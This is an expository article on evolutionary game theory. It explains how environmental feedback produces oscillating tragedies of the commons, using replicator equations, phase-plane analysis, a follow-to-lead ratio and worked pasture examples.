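# Oscillating Tragedies of the Commons: How Environmental Feedback Produces Cycles in Population Games

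## Social dilemmas whose payoffs change with the environment

An oscillating tragedy of the commons is a cycle in which users deplete a shared resource, hold back once it is poor, and deplete it again after it recovers. The name dates from 2016. Most work on the subject is mathematical and tracks how the share of users who show restraint and the condition of the resource change over time.

The usual example is a pasture that many herders share. When the grass is thick, an extra cow costs little to fatten, so a herder gains by adding one. When the ground is nearly bare, the same cow costs more to keep than it returns, and herders with smaller herds do better. But herd sizes also change the grass, since large herds strip it and small ones let it grow back. This year's herd sizes therefore affect which herd size is more profitable next year. The system might settle at a moderately grazed pasture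 with a mix of large and small herds, end in bare ground, or keep cycling between thick and sparse grass.

The older and more famous story about the pasture has no such loop. The biologist Garrett Hardin told it in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, a passage from a 1968 article in *Science*, borrowing the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herder who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1. All the herders share the damage from the extra overgrazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. With a hundred herders that might be a hundredth, which leaves a profit of about 0.99. Every herder therefore keeps adding animals, and "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." In a 1998 essay on the website of the Garrett Hardin Society, Hardin wrote that his weightiest mistake, to judge from the critics, had been to leave out the word "unmanaged".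 The argument concerns a pasture with no rules about who may graze what.

Hardin also assumes that a herder's gain from adding an animal stays at +1 however little grass remains, and models of cycles drop that assumption. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, describe a fishery where the private gain from overuse shrinks and then becomes a loss as the stock falls. Revenue is the product of price, efficiency, fish stock and effort, while each unit of effort costs the same. If a unit costs 4 and would bring in 10 from a full stock, fishing harder is profitable only while the stock is above 40% of full. Below that, boats that fish less lose less money, so they have a reason to cut back even without altruism or foresight. The advantage can also reverse among microbes, by a different mechanism. In an example from Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016),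 in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, bacteria that make a shared nutrient, which takes resources to produce, may have the advantage while it is scarce and lose out to non-producers once it is plentiful.

### Fixed payoffs

The simplest case leaves out the changing resource. Individuals meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or defects. Cooperating means using the resource with restraint or helping to restore it. Two cooperators get R = 3 each, and two defectors get P = 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S = 0 and the defector gets T = 5. Defecting gives the higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning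 the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

Evolutionary game theory asks what such payoffs do to a whole population over time. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so the average payoffs to the two strategies are

πC = 3x + 0(1−x) = 3x

πD = 5x + 1(1−x) = 1 + 4x

The replicator equation, the standard rule for how strategies spread, makes a strategy's share grow in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population average. For cooperators that is dx/dt = x(πC − average), where the average is xπC + (1−x)πD. Subtracting the average from πC leaves (1−x)(πC − πD), and so

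dx/dt = x(1−x)(πC − πD)

The factor x(1−x) is never negative. It stops the motion when only one strategy is left, and the payoff difference decides the direction. In the prisoner's dilemma that difference is 3x − (1 + 4x) = −(1 + x), which gives

dx/dt = −x(1−x)(1+x)

The right-hand side is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so even a population that starts with 99% cooperators ends with none. The average payoff is 1 + 3x − x², which drops from 3 to 1 as x goes from 1 to 0. Defectors always earn more than cooperators, but everyone earns less as defection spreads.

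Now swap the rows of the payoff matrix, so that cooperators receive 5 and 1 and defectors receive 3 and 0. The payoff difference becomes (1 + 4x) − 3x = 1 + x, and

dx/dt = x(1−x)(1+x)

Cooperation takes over from any starting point that includes some cooperators. The two behaviours are the same as before, but their rewards have switched.

The players need not be rational, or even animals, because successful strategies can spread through inheritance in biology and through social learning in culture (Sigmund, 2011, *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*). Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show that one simple rule for copying among people leads to the same equation as breeding among bacteria. Every so often, a person compares their payoff with that of a randomly chosen person. If the other person is doing better, the first copies their strategy with a probability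 proportional to the gap in payoffs. Otherwise, the first person doesn't switch. When cooperators are ahead, only defectors switch. Defectors compare themselves with cooperators at a rate proportional to x(1−x), and the probability of copying is α(πC − πD) for some constant α. Multiplying this rate by the probability of copying gives the replicator equation again, with α setting the pace.

The equation makes the strong assumptions that the population is effectively infinite and mixes at random, and that a strategy that has died out never comes back. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, object to another assumption, that the game accounts for all differences in growth. In their example, which has the payoff ranking of a prisoner's dilemma, defectors eliminate cooperators when both types grow at rate 1 on their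 own. If the cooperators' own growth rate is raised to 1.5 with the same game, the two types coexist. This is a serious concern for microbes, since two strains can easily differ in more than whether they share.

### Payoffs that move with the resource

Let n be the condition of the resource, from 0 when depleted to 1 when replete. Write R0, S0, T0 and P0 for the payoffs in the depleted state and R1, S1, T1 and P1 for those in the replete state. Weitz and colleagues, and after them Tilman and colleagues, take every payoff in between to be a weighted average of the two extremes:

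payoff at n = (1−n) × depleted payoff + n × replete payoff

The swapped game can represent the depleted state and the prisoner's dilemma the replete one. At n = 0.25, a cooperator who meets a cooperator gets 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5, so cooperation still earns more. The two strategies tie at n = 0.5, and defection earns more above that. The linear blend is used for convenience, and payoffs that change nonlinearly with n could behave differently.

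One thing about these numbers looks wrong. Two cooperators earn 5 on a ruined pasture and only 3 on a lush one. It turns out not to matter for the dynamics, because the replicator equation responds only to differences between strategies that face the same opponent. Subtract 4 from both payoffs against a cooperator in the depleted game, so that R0 = 1 and T0 = −1, and every path stays exactly as it was. (The herders' welfare is another matter.) Eight payoffs therefore boil down to four differences, which Tilman and colleagues interpret as incentives to lead or to follow a change of behaviour:

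| Resource and switch | Gain from being first to switch | Gain from switching after everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted, from defection to cooperation | l0 = S0 − P0 | f0 = R0 − T0 |
| Replete, from cooperation to defection | l1 = T1 − R1 | f1 = P1 − S1 |

Their names for these are memorable. On a rich resource, l1 is the incentive to lead a gold rush and f1 the incentive to follow one. On a poor resource, l0 and f0 are the incentives to lead and to follow an environmental movement. Written out with them, a cooperator's advantage over a defector is

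πC − πD = (1−n)[(1−x)l0 + x·f0] − n[x·l1 + (1−x)f1]

The first bracket is the gain from cooperating on a depleted resource, and the second is the gain from defecting on a replete one. In the running example, l0 = 1, f0 = 2, l1 = 2 and f1 = 1, so the expression simplifies to (1+x)(1−2n).

The gains from leading and following can differ. They are equal in the simple fishery, where an hour's fishing earns the same at a given stock whatever the other boats are doing. If fishers learn from each other, though, a method becomes more productive as more of them adopt it, and the gain from following rises relative to the gain from leading. The loop also needs someone who benefits from restraint before others have joined in. Hardin's herders don't meet this condition. Their l0 is negative, because the first to hold back on a ruined pasture loses a cow and gets nothing in return.

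### Why a cycle needs a second variable

If n is fixed, the population cannot cycle, whatever the payoffs. The replicator equation for two strategies is then a single first-order equation, and it is autonomous, meaning that the rate of change of x depends only on x. A cycle would have to pass through a value such as x = 0.4 once while rising and once while falling, which is impossible because x has only one rate of change at each value.

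There is another way to see it, which the theoretical biology course Dynamics of Living Systems' *Flows on the Line* sets out. Any such equation, dx/dt = F(x), describes a ball that slides down a landscape whose height is V(x) = −∫F(x)dx. The height changes at the rate −F(x)², so it falls until the ball stops. For the prisoner's dilemma V = x²/2 − x⁴/4, a slope that drops from 1/4 at full cooperation to 0 at full defection. Something that only ever goes downhill can't return to where it started. (The argument needs continuous time. A single equation that jumps in discrete steps can oscillate, and can even be chaotic.)

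Adding a second variable, the condition of the grass, makes a cycle possible but doesn't guarantee one. The population can pass x = 0.4 when the grass is good and restraint is declining, and pass it again when the grass is poor and restraint is recovering.

The two variables can be plotted on a phase plane, a square with x on the horizontal axis and n on the vertical axis. Each point is a state of the system, and a curve shows how that state changes. Time has no axis, so arrows on the curve show the direction of change. In the bottom left corner, the pasture is depleted and everyone defects. In the top right corner, the pasture is replete and everyone cooperates.

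To fill in the arrows for the running example, suppose the grass improves when more than a third of the herders show restraint and deteriorates when fewer do. The grass then improves to the right of the vertical line x = 1/3 and deteriorates to the left. Cooperation spreads below the horizontal line n = 1/2, and defection spreads above it. A path that starts at the lower right, with many cooperators on poor grass, heads up and to the right because both x and n increase. Once it crosses n = 1/2, defection has the higher payoff, so the path bends left while the grass is still improving. Left of x = 1/3, the grass starts to deteriorate and the path turns down. When n falls below 1/2, cooperation has the higher payoff again and the path swings back to the right. The path runs counterclockwise around the point where the two lines cross, x = 1/3 and n = 1/2. At that point neither x nor n changes.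 Such a rest point is called an interior equilibrium because both strategies are present and the resource is neither empty nor full.

The four arrows show which way a path rotates, but not whether it spirals inward, spirals outward or forms a closed loop. That depends on the sizes of the incentives and on how the resource responds.

### What happens after a small push

The easiest way to tell the possibilities apart is to imagine a disturbance, such as a dry summer that slightly reduces the grass.

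A system at a stable equilibrium returns to it after a disturbance. It may overshoot several times on the way, with smaller and smaller swings, so a few good and bad years in a record don't prove that there is a lasting cycle.

If the system is on a neutral orbit, a dry summer moves it to a slightly larger or smaller closed loop, and it does not return to the old one. Similarly, a frictionless pendulum keeps swinging at whatever width the last knock gave it.

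A stable limit cycle is like a pendulum clock, which recovers its usual swing after a nudge. The path returns to the original loop, with the same size and period, though it may run a little early or late. The loop is isolated, meaning no other closed loops lie right beside it.

A heteroclinic cycle connects unstable rest points, for instance the four corners of the square, where paths approach each corner along one edge and leave along the next. If the cycle is attracting, a nearby path gets closer to the corners on every circuit. Because motion near a rest point is slow, the path spends longer near each successive corner, and the cycle has no fixed period. A push away from the edge shortens the path's current stay near a corner, but later stays lengthen again. The pasture would appear to collapse for a very long time, recover suddenly, and then collapse for even longer.

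Rock-scissors-paper can produce all four types of behavior. The shares of players using each strategy add up to one, so the game has two free variables, as does the system of x and n. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the results for a version in which each win adds b to a player's payoff and each loss subtracts a. Under the replicator equation, the even mixture is a stable equilibrium if b is larger than a. If the two are equal, neutral orbits surround it. If a is larger than b, paths spiral outward to a heteroclinic cycle through the three pure strategies. The replicator equation with three strategies never produces a limit cycle. However, paths do converge to a limit cycle if a is larger than b and players, instead of copying each other, switch a few at a time to the best reply to the current population.

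## The basic two-equation model and its closed orbits

The 2016 model that gave the oscillating tragedy its name has only two equations. Cooperators spread according to the replicator equation, with payoffs that now depend on the state of the resource:

dx/dt = x(1−x)[πC(x,n) − πD(x,n)]

The resource responds to what the users do:

dn/dt = ε n(1−n)[θx − (1−x)]

The square bracket in the resource equation is the rate of repair minus the rate of damage. Cooperators, a share x of the population, restore the resource at rate θ, and defectors, a share 1−x, degrade it at rate 1. The resource holds steady when x = 1/(1+θ). If θ = 2, for example, one herder who shows restraint makes up for two who don't, so the grass holds steady when a third of the herders cooperate.

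The factor n(1−n) keeps n between 0 and 1. It also makes grass under full cooperation recover along an S-shaped curve, slowly from nearly bare ground, fastest when half grown, and slowly again as n nears 1. At n = 0 nothing grows back, so the grass can recover from a collapse only if at least a little of it survives.

The last factor, ε, sets how fast the resource changes compared with the strategies. Weitz and colleagues put ε in front of dx/dt, which measures time on the resource's timescale. Dividing their time by ε moves ε to the equation for dn/dt without changing its value, so with ε = 0.1, one unit of their time is ten units of the strategy time used here.

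Tilman and colleagues point out that the resource in this model has no dynamics of its own and changes only because of what users do. If the share of cooperators stays at 1/(1+θ), the pasture stays as lush or sparse as it already is, whereas real grass would keep growing towards whatever the soil could support.

### Five rest points

In the simplest version, the depleted game is the replete game with its rows swapped, as in the running example. The payoff difference then splits into two factors:

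πC − πD = [(P−S)(1−x) + (T−R)x](1−2n)

Here R, S, T and P are the payoffs in the replete environment. Since T > R and P > S, the square bracket is always positive, so the advantage switches from cooperators to defectors at n = 1/2, whatever the exact values of the four payoffs.

The share of cooperators stops changing when x = 0, x = 1 or n = 1/2. The resource stops changing when n = 0, n = 1 or x = 1/(1+θ). Both stop changing at the four corners of the square and at one interior equilibrium, (1/(1+θ), 1/2).

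No corner is stable, because at each one something that is rare grows exponentially:

| Corner (x, n) | What shrinks nearby, and how fast | What grows nearby, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): all defect, bare ground | the remaining grass, at ε | cooperators, at P − S |
| (1, 0): all cooperate, bare ground | defectors, at T − R | grass, at εθ |
| (1, 1): all cooperate, full grass | the shortfall in grass, at εθ | defectors, at T − R |
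| (0, 1): all defect, full grass | cooperators, at P − S | the shortfall in grass, at ε |

A path can therefore approach a corner but can't stay there unless it starts on an edge of the square where one of the ingredients is missing.

At the interior equilibrium, let u be a small deviation in x and v a small deviation in n. Keeping only the terms proportional to u and v gives

du/dt = −Av, where A = 2x\*(1−x\*)[(P−S)(1−x\*) + (T−R)x\*]

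dv/dt = Bu, where B = ε(1+θ)/4

with x\* = 1/(1+θ). A surplus of grass erodes restraint, and a surplus of restraint improves the grass. However, a surplus of grass has no direct effect on the growth of grass, and a surplus of restraint has none on the spread of restraint. These are the equations of a weight on a frictionless spring. Their eigenvalues, the numbers that say whether a small deviation grows, shrinks or oscillates, are ±i√(AB). They have no real part, so small deviations go round and round without growing or shrinking. Substituting for x\* gives

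AB = εθ[(T−R) + θ(P−S)] / [2(1+θ)²]

and one circuit takes 2π/√(AB).

For R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1, θ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the equilibrium is (1/3, 1/2) and AB is 0.8/18, or about 0.044. A small circuit takes about 30 units of strategy time, or about 3 of the units that Weitz and colleagues use. The period is inversely proportional to the square root of ε, so it only doubles if the grass responds four times more slowly. Restraint peaks when the grass is halfway through its recovery, a quarter of a circuit (about 7.5 units of strategy time) before the grass peaks.

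### A quantity that never changes

Eigenvalues describe only very small swings. Even when they are purely imaginary, the terms left out of the spring equations could turn the loops into slow spirals, inward or outward. Weitz and colleagues rule this out by finding a constant of motion, a quantity that stays the same along each path, as energy does for the spring.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and because the payoff difference splits into a factor in x and a factor in n, each variable can go to its own side:

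[(1+θ)x − 1] dx / {x(1−x)[(P−S)(1−x) + (T−R)x]} = (1−2n) dn / [εn(1−n)]

Both sides can now be integrated separately. With the example's payoffs and θ = 2, the left side becomes (3x−1)/[x(1−x)(1+x)], which equals −1/x + 1/(1−x) + 2/(1+x). Its integral is −ln x − ln(1−x) + 2 ln(1+x). The integral of the right side is (1/ε) ln[n(1−n)]. The two integrals can differ only by a constant, so along any path

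H = (1/ε) ln[n(1−n)] + ln x + ln(1−x) − 2 ln(1+x)

stays fixed. It is easy to check. As the path moves, the part of H that contains n changes at the rate (1−2n)(3x−1), and the part that contains x changes at exactly minus that rate.

H has a single maximum, at the interior equilibrium (x = 1/3, n = 1/2). It decreases as x or n moves away from these values in either direction, and falls to minus infinity at the edges of the square. H is constant along each path, so a path that starts inside the square but away from the equilibrium follows a single contour of H, which is a closed loop. The loop contains no rest points, so the path returns to its starting point and repeats the same circuit forever. The same argument works for any symmetric payoffs with T > R and P > S.

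The loops are therefore neutral orbits and not limit cycles, since each has others right beside it.

### One circuit of the pasture

Near the bottom left corner, almost everyone defects and the ground is almost bare. Restraint has a higher payoff there, so the share of cooperators grows. In the running example, it can rise from 1% to 99% in about 6.5 units of time.

The path is now near the bottom right corner, and the grass begins to recover. The recovery is slow because ε is only 0.1. Even with everyone cooperating, n takes about 46 time units to rise from 0.01 to 0.99.

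Overuse becomes the better choice halfway up, at n = 1/2, but defectors increase very slowly at first. Under the replicator equation, new defectors arise only by copying existing ones or descending from them, and very few remain because their numbers fell while the grass was poor. The grass keeps improving while they recover, which carries the path up to the top right corner.

Once defectors are numerous, they take over quickly, and the path runs along the top to the upper left. The grass then declines half as fast as it recovered, since θ = 2, and takes about 92 time units to fall from 0.99 to 0.01. Cooperation has the higher payoff again once n drops below 1/2, but this time few cooperators are left, and the pasture is nearly bare before their numbers recover.

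H gives the extremes of every loop without simulation, because x reaches its minimum and maximum when n = 1/2, and n reaches its minimum and maximum when x = 1/3. The table covers four of the five starting points that Weitz and colleagues plotted. The H values are theirs, and the other values follow from the equations.

| Start (x, n) | H | Range of x | Range of n | Length of one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
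| (0.4, 0.45) | −16.1 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 30 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | −18.2 | 0.01 to 0.95 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 40 |
| (0.8, 0.15) | −23.6 | 0.00006 to 0.9998 | 0.13 to 0.87 | 62 |
| (0.9, 0.01) | −49.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to almost 1 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 147 |

The small loops are much more believable than the big ones as a model of real herders. In the last row, cooperators shrink to about two in ten quadrillion and then come back. In a real community, the last of them would have disappeared long before that, and the cycle would have ended. Even in the third row, the population would have to be well over ten thousand for one cooperator to remain at the low point.

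The effect of a disturbance depends heavily on its timing. On the smallest loop in the table, a drought that lowers n by 0.055 when the grass is at its peak puts the pasture exactly on the interior equilibrium, and the cycle stops. If the same drought comes when the grass is at its lowest, the share of cooperators swings between 10% and 68% instead of between 20% and 50%.

Disturbances can't change the long-run averages of x and n, so these averages can't distinguish a pasture that swings widely from one that stays constant. Over a full circuit, ln[n/(1−n)] returns to its starting value, so its rate of change, ε[(1+θ)x − 1], must average zero. The average of x is therefore exactly 1/(1+θ). On the largest loop in the table, x is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the herders spend about 49 of the 147 time units showing restraint and 98 overgrazing. H depends on n only through n(1−n), so the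 upper half of each loop is a mirror image of the lower half. The path covers matching stretches at the same speed, so the average of n is 1/2 on every loop.

The mirror symmetry means that replacing n with 1−n and reversing time leaves the equations unchanged. Gong, Gao and Cao (2018), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics for Two Interacting Populations under Environmental Feedback*, use this kind of reversibility to prove that periodic orbits exist when two separate populations share one resource and each plays only against the other. That system has three variables, so the energy argument for a single population no longer applies. It also has a line of interior equilibria instead of a single point, because less restraint in one population can be offset by more in the other.

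### The environment as an opponent

Closed loops around a central point were familiar in game theory long before 2016. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser would always have done better to switch.

The resource equation has the same form as a replicator equation, so n can stand for the share of a second population that plays "replete" while the rest play "depleted". The bracket θx − (1−x) is then a payoff difference. Against a cooperator, "replete" earns θ more than "depleted", and against a defector it earns 1 less. The resource side of the game therefore gains from a match, with replete going with cooperation and depleted with defection. The herders gain from a mismatch, since they do best by cooperating on poor grass and defecting on rich grass. If θ = 1 and T − R = P − S, this is matching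 pennies exactly, apart from the size of the stakes. (The grass has no aims, but the mathematics doesn't require any.)

Hofbauer analysed games between two populations with two strategies each and found a constant of motion by the same separation of variables. It is a weighted sum of ln x, ln(1−x), ln y and ln(1−y), where y is the share of the second population using one of its strategies. In games with the circular structure of matching pennies, closed orbits surround the interior equilibrium. He notes that the equations resemble the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. When T − R = P − S, the symmetric pasture model is a special case of his equations, with n in place of y.

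Treating the environment as a player also helps with games that have more strategies. Inspired by the 2016 model, Mai, Panageas and colleagues (2017), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors, Differential Games and Biological Diversity*, modelled several species playing rock-paper-scissors in an environment that shifts to favour whichever species are rare. The environment follows its own replicator equation. They found a constant of motion that would become infinite if any species died out, and concluded that none does. With this many variables a path need not close up, but almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. As with the largest loop on the pasture, though, a species can become extremely rare without reaching zero.

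Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared*, showed that this changing rock-paper-scissors contest is equivalent to a fixed game with the environment as an extra player. Once the payoffs are rescaled, the game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gains equal the other's losses. They extended the result to a broad class of changing zero-sum games and proved that behaviour averaged over time settles at equilibrium values, even though the behaviour itself never does. The same is true of x and n in the pasture.

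The comparison is limited because Skoulakis and colleagues build their games by adding up payoffs from contests between pairs of players. When T − R and P − S differ, as they do in the running example, a herder's gain from switching depends on the amount of grass multiplied by what the other herders are doing, and a sum of pairwise contests can't represent that product. The orbits in the pasture model still close, because the payoff difference is still a function of x times a function of n.

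### How easily the loops break

A little friction is enough to stop the cycles. Brown and Taddei (2007), in *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas*, had already coupled a replicator equation to a lasting shared resource nine years earlier. Their resource is something that cooperators make, such as an enzyme that bacteria release, and it lingers after its makers have gone. If g is the amount of it, then

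dg/dt = cx − ug

where c is the rate of production and u the rate of decay. They studied several games, and the one closest to the pasture is the snowdrift game, in which it is best to cooperate if the other player defects and to defect if the other player cooperates. In their example, cooperators have the advantage when g is below 0.5 and defectors have it above, so the loop runs in the same direction as on the pasture.

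The difference is the term −ug. The more of the good there is, the faster it decays, whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors, and this damps the swings. With c and u both at 0.01, each swing near the equilibrium is a little over half the size of the one before. If both rates are above 1, there are no swings. Even so, in Brown and Taddei's simulations starting with none of the good, either cooperators or defectors almost completely dominated for the first 250 time units. Someone who saw only that period could easily mistake the approach to a stable mixture for a permanent cycle. The 2016 model lacks this damping because its resource doesn't grow or decay on its own.

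The payoffs also have to balance exactly. In terms of the incentives to lead and follow, the symmetric case has l0 = f1 = P − S and f0 = l1 = T − R. The follow-to-lead ratio, ρ, is the product of the two incentives to follow divided by the product of the two incentives to lead, and so

ρ = f0·f1 / (l0·l1) = (T−R)(P−S) / [(P−S)(T−R)] = 1

Changing θ or ε reshapes the loops but leaves them closed, because neither appears in ρ. Changing a single payoff, however, can stop them from closing. If T1, the reward for being the first to overgraze a rich pasture, rises from 5 to 5.5, ρ falls to 0.8 and small swings shrink by more than 40% on every circuit. If T1 falls to 4.5, ρ rises to 1.33 and small swings roughly double on every circuit. A 10% change in one of the eight payoffs therefore determines whether the pasture settles down or swings ever more widely, and there is no reason to expect the payoffs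 of real herders or bacteria to have exactly the values that produce closed loops.

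## When cycles grow, when they die out and when the resource collapses

Unless the payoffs balance exactly, the closed loops become spirals. If all four incentives are positive, cooperating earns more when the pasture is bare and defecting earns more when it is full, whatever the other herders do. The spirals then wind inward when the follow-to-lead ratio ρ is below 1 and outward when it is above 1. If any incentive is negative, the pasture can also collapse permanently.

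### Why following has to outweigh leading

Cooperators and defectors earn the same along a line that runs from the left edge of the square phase plane to the right edge. Cooperation spreads below this tie line and declines above it. The line was horizontal in the symmetric model, at n = 1/2, but other payoffs tilt it.

At the left edge almost everyone defects. A herder who switches to cooperation there gains l0 on bare ground and loses f1 on full grass, so the strategies tie where (1−n)l0 = n·f1. At the right edge almost everyone cooperates, and they tie where (1−n)f0 = n·l1. The two ends of the line are therefore at

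left end: n = l0/(l0 + f1)

right end: n = f0/(f0 + l1)

The right end is higher exactly when f0·f1 is larger than l0·l1, which is the same as ρ > 1.

If the tie line slopes up to the right, adding a few cooperators at the interior equilibrium moves the system below the line, where cooperation earns more, so cooperators become still more common. Removing a few moves it above the line, and more cooperators switch to defection, so the disturbance grows in both cases. If the line slopes down to the right, both disturbances shrink.

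A change of behaviour reinforces itself when the incentive to join it is stronger than the incentive to start it. This doesn't have to be true of both the gold rush and the environmental movement, because ρ compares products of these incentives. A strong enough incentive to follow the movement can outweigh a gold rush in which the incentive to lead is stronger than the incentive to follow.

The Jacobian, the matrix of coefficients for small deviations, confirms the picture. The equilibrium is at

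x\* = 1/(1+θ)

n\* = (f0 + θl0)/K, where K = f0 + θl0 + l1 + θf1

With u and v again standing for small deviations in x and n,

du/dt = au − bv

dv/dt = cu

where

a = θ(f0·f1 − l0·l1) / [(1+θ)K]

b = θK/(1+θ)³

c = ε(1+θ)n\*(1−n\*)

The two eigenvalues add up to a and multiply to bc. Since bc is positive, their real parts have the same sign as a, which is positive exactly when ρ exceeds 1. In the symmetric model a was zero, so the system behaved like a frictionless spring. A positive a acts like reverse friction and pushes the share of cooperators further in the direction it has already moved.

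The grass has no damping of its own, so the relative speed ε appears only in c. Changing ε therefore alters the pace of the swings but not the sign of a. Weitz and colleagues varied ε from 0.1 to 10 in simulations, and the long-run outcome stayed the same. Tilman and colleagues found that in other resource models, the speed of the response can determine whether the system cycles or reaches a steady state.

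The restoration ratio θ cancels for a different reason. It sets x\*, which determines where the equilibrium lies on the tie line. But the line slopes in one direction, up or down, across the whole square, so the answer is the same at every point on it.

### A pasture with widening swings

Weitz and colleagues work through an example with ε = 0.1, θ = 2 and these payoffs:

| | Cooperator meets cooperator (R) | Cooperator meets defector (S) | Defector meets cooperator (T) | Defector meets defector (P) |
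|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Replete | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

The incentives are l0 = 0.25, f0 = 1.5, l1 = 0.5 and f1 = 0.25, so ρ = 0.375/0.125 = 3. Here the gold rush does favour its leaders, since l1 is twice f1, but on poor grass the incentive to follow is six times the incentive to lead. The equilibrium is at x = 1/3 and n = 2/3. A small swing around it takes about 53 units of strategy time to complete a cycle, and by then it is more than four times as large.

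If the grass changes slowly enough, the herders settle on a strategy before it moves noticeably, and this case shows where the growth leads. The tie line runs from n = 1/2 on the left to n = 3/4 on the right. From any starting mixture, cooperation takes over when the grass is below 1/2, and defection takes over when it is above 3/4. In between, whichever strategy is already common enough wins. At n = 0.6, for example, cooperation takes over if more than about 14% of herders cooperate, and defection takes over otherwise.

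This seems to describe a limit cycle, which has a fixed size. A pasture full of cooperators would improve until n = 3/4, when the population would flip to defection. The pasture would then deteriorate until n = 1/2, when the population would flip back. Engineers and physicists would call this pattern of slow drifts and fast jumps a relaxation oscillation.

But the jumps come too late. As on the neutral orbits, defectors are already rare by the time the state of the grass gives them an advantage, and the grass keeps improving while their numbers recover.

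The delay in each switch can be calculated in the limit of very slow grass. Near x = 1, the share of defectors grows at the rate 2n − 1.5, and the grass changes at the rate 2εn(1−n). Dividing the first rate by the second and integrating shows that defectors return to their starting share when n³(1−n) returns to its starting value. If the herders switched to cooperation at n = 0.5, they switch to defection at about n = 0.92 instead of 0.75. On the left side of the square, the matching quantity is n(1−n), so they return to cooperation at about 0.08 instead of 0.5. Each late switch makes the following ones later, so the next switch to defection comes at 0.9995 and the next return to cooperation at 0.0005.

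### Why each circuit takes longer

A path close to the edge of the square spends most of its time near the corners. It approaches each corner along one edge at the attracting rate and leaves along the next at the repelling rate. The table gives both rates for each corner, along with the time the path spends near each corner in the worked example, assuming it spends 100 time units near the first.

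| Corner (x, n) | Attracting rate | Repelling rate | Time spent there | Time on the next circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0): all defect, bare ground | ε | l0 | 100 | 300 |
| (1, 0): all cooperate, bare ground | f0 | εθ | 50 | 150 |
| (1, 1): all cooperate, full grass | εθ | l1 | 150 | 450 |
| (0, 1): all defect, full grass | f1 | ε | 300 | 900 |
| Whole circuit | | | 600 | 1,800 |

During the 100 time units at the first corner, the remaining grass shrinks at the rate ε = 0.1. At the second corner it grows at εθ = 0.2, so it needs 50 units to recover. Defectors decline at the rate f0 = 1.5 during those 50 units. Once the grass is full, they grow at l1 = 0.5 and need 150 units to recover. The shortfall in grass shrinks at 0.2 over those 150 units, then grows at 0.1, so the grass stays close to full for another 300 units. Cooperators decline at f1 = 0.25 during those 300 units. When the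 path returns to the first corner, they grow at l0 = 0.25 and take 300 units to recover, compared with 100 on the previous circuit.

At each corner, whatever is growing back has to make up for its decline at the previous one. Over a whole circuit, the time spent near a corner therefore grows by a factor of

(ε × f0 × εθ × f1) / (l0 × εθ × l1 × ε) = f0·f1/(l0·l1) = ρ

The speed ε and the restoration ratio θ cancel again, because each rate of grass growth or decline appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The time spent moving between corners hardly affects the total, because it stays about the same on every circuit while the time spent near the corners grows.

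The factor of three holds only for late circuits. Near the equilibrium, a circuit still takes about 53 units. By the end of the first circuit in the table, the share of cooperators has fallen to about three in 10³³, which is less than one individual in any real population.

Time averages were fixed on the neutral orbits, but on the widening spiral they never settle, because each new stay near a corner is long enough to shift the average of everything before it. Calculated from the times in the table, the running average of cooperation keeps moving between about 25% and 50%, and that of the grass between 0.5 and 0.75. Measuring the pasture for ten times as long would therefore not give a more reliable average.

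### Proving that there is no limit cycle

Swings that grow throughout a simulation could still level off at a limit cycle if the simulation ran longer. A reviewer of the paper suggested that Weitz and colleagues investigate where the oscillations end up, and their proof is in an appendix.

It uses a theorem of Hofbauer's about heteroclinic cycles. The corner rates go into a four-by-four matrix, with the repelling rates on the diagonal and the attracting rates, as negative numbers, next to them. The theorem says that the cycle attracts nearby paths if any leading principal minor is negative. These minors are the determinants of the top-left blocks of size one, two, three and four. The first three are products of repelling rates, so they are positive. The fourth is the determinant of the whole matrix:

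ε²θ(l0·l1 − f0·f1)

It is negative exactly when ρ exceeds 1, and the loop around the edge of the square then attracts paths that come near it.

Paths near the equilibrium move away from it, and paths near the edge of the square move toward the edge, but there could still be two limit cycles in between, a stable one inside an unstable one. Paths that started near the equilibrium would then never reach the edge.

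Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) show in *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* that there are no closed loops unless ρ = 1. The arrows on the phase plane can be pictured as the flow of a fluid. Multiplying the flow by a positive function of x and n changes how fast the fluid moves but not the paths it takes. Gong and colleagues use a product of powers of x, 1−x, n and 1−n, with exponents chosen so that the rescaled fluid expands everywhere inside the square if ρ is above 1 and contracts everywhere if ρ is below 1. If there were a closed loop, fluid would have to flow out across it in the first case and in across it in the second. Neither is possible, because the flow runs along the loop.

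If ρ = 1, the rescaled fluid neither expands nor contracts. There is then a constant of motion, as in the symmetric model, and all closed loops are neutral. This happens for any positive incentives with f0·f1 = l0·l1, even if the depleted and replete games don't mirror each other.

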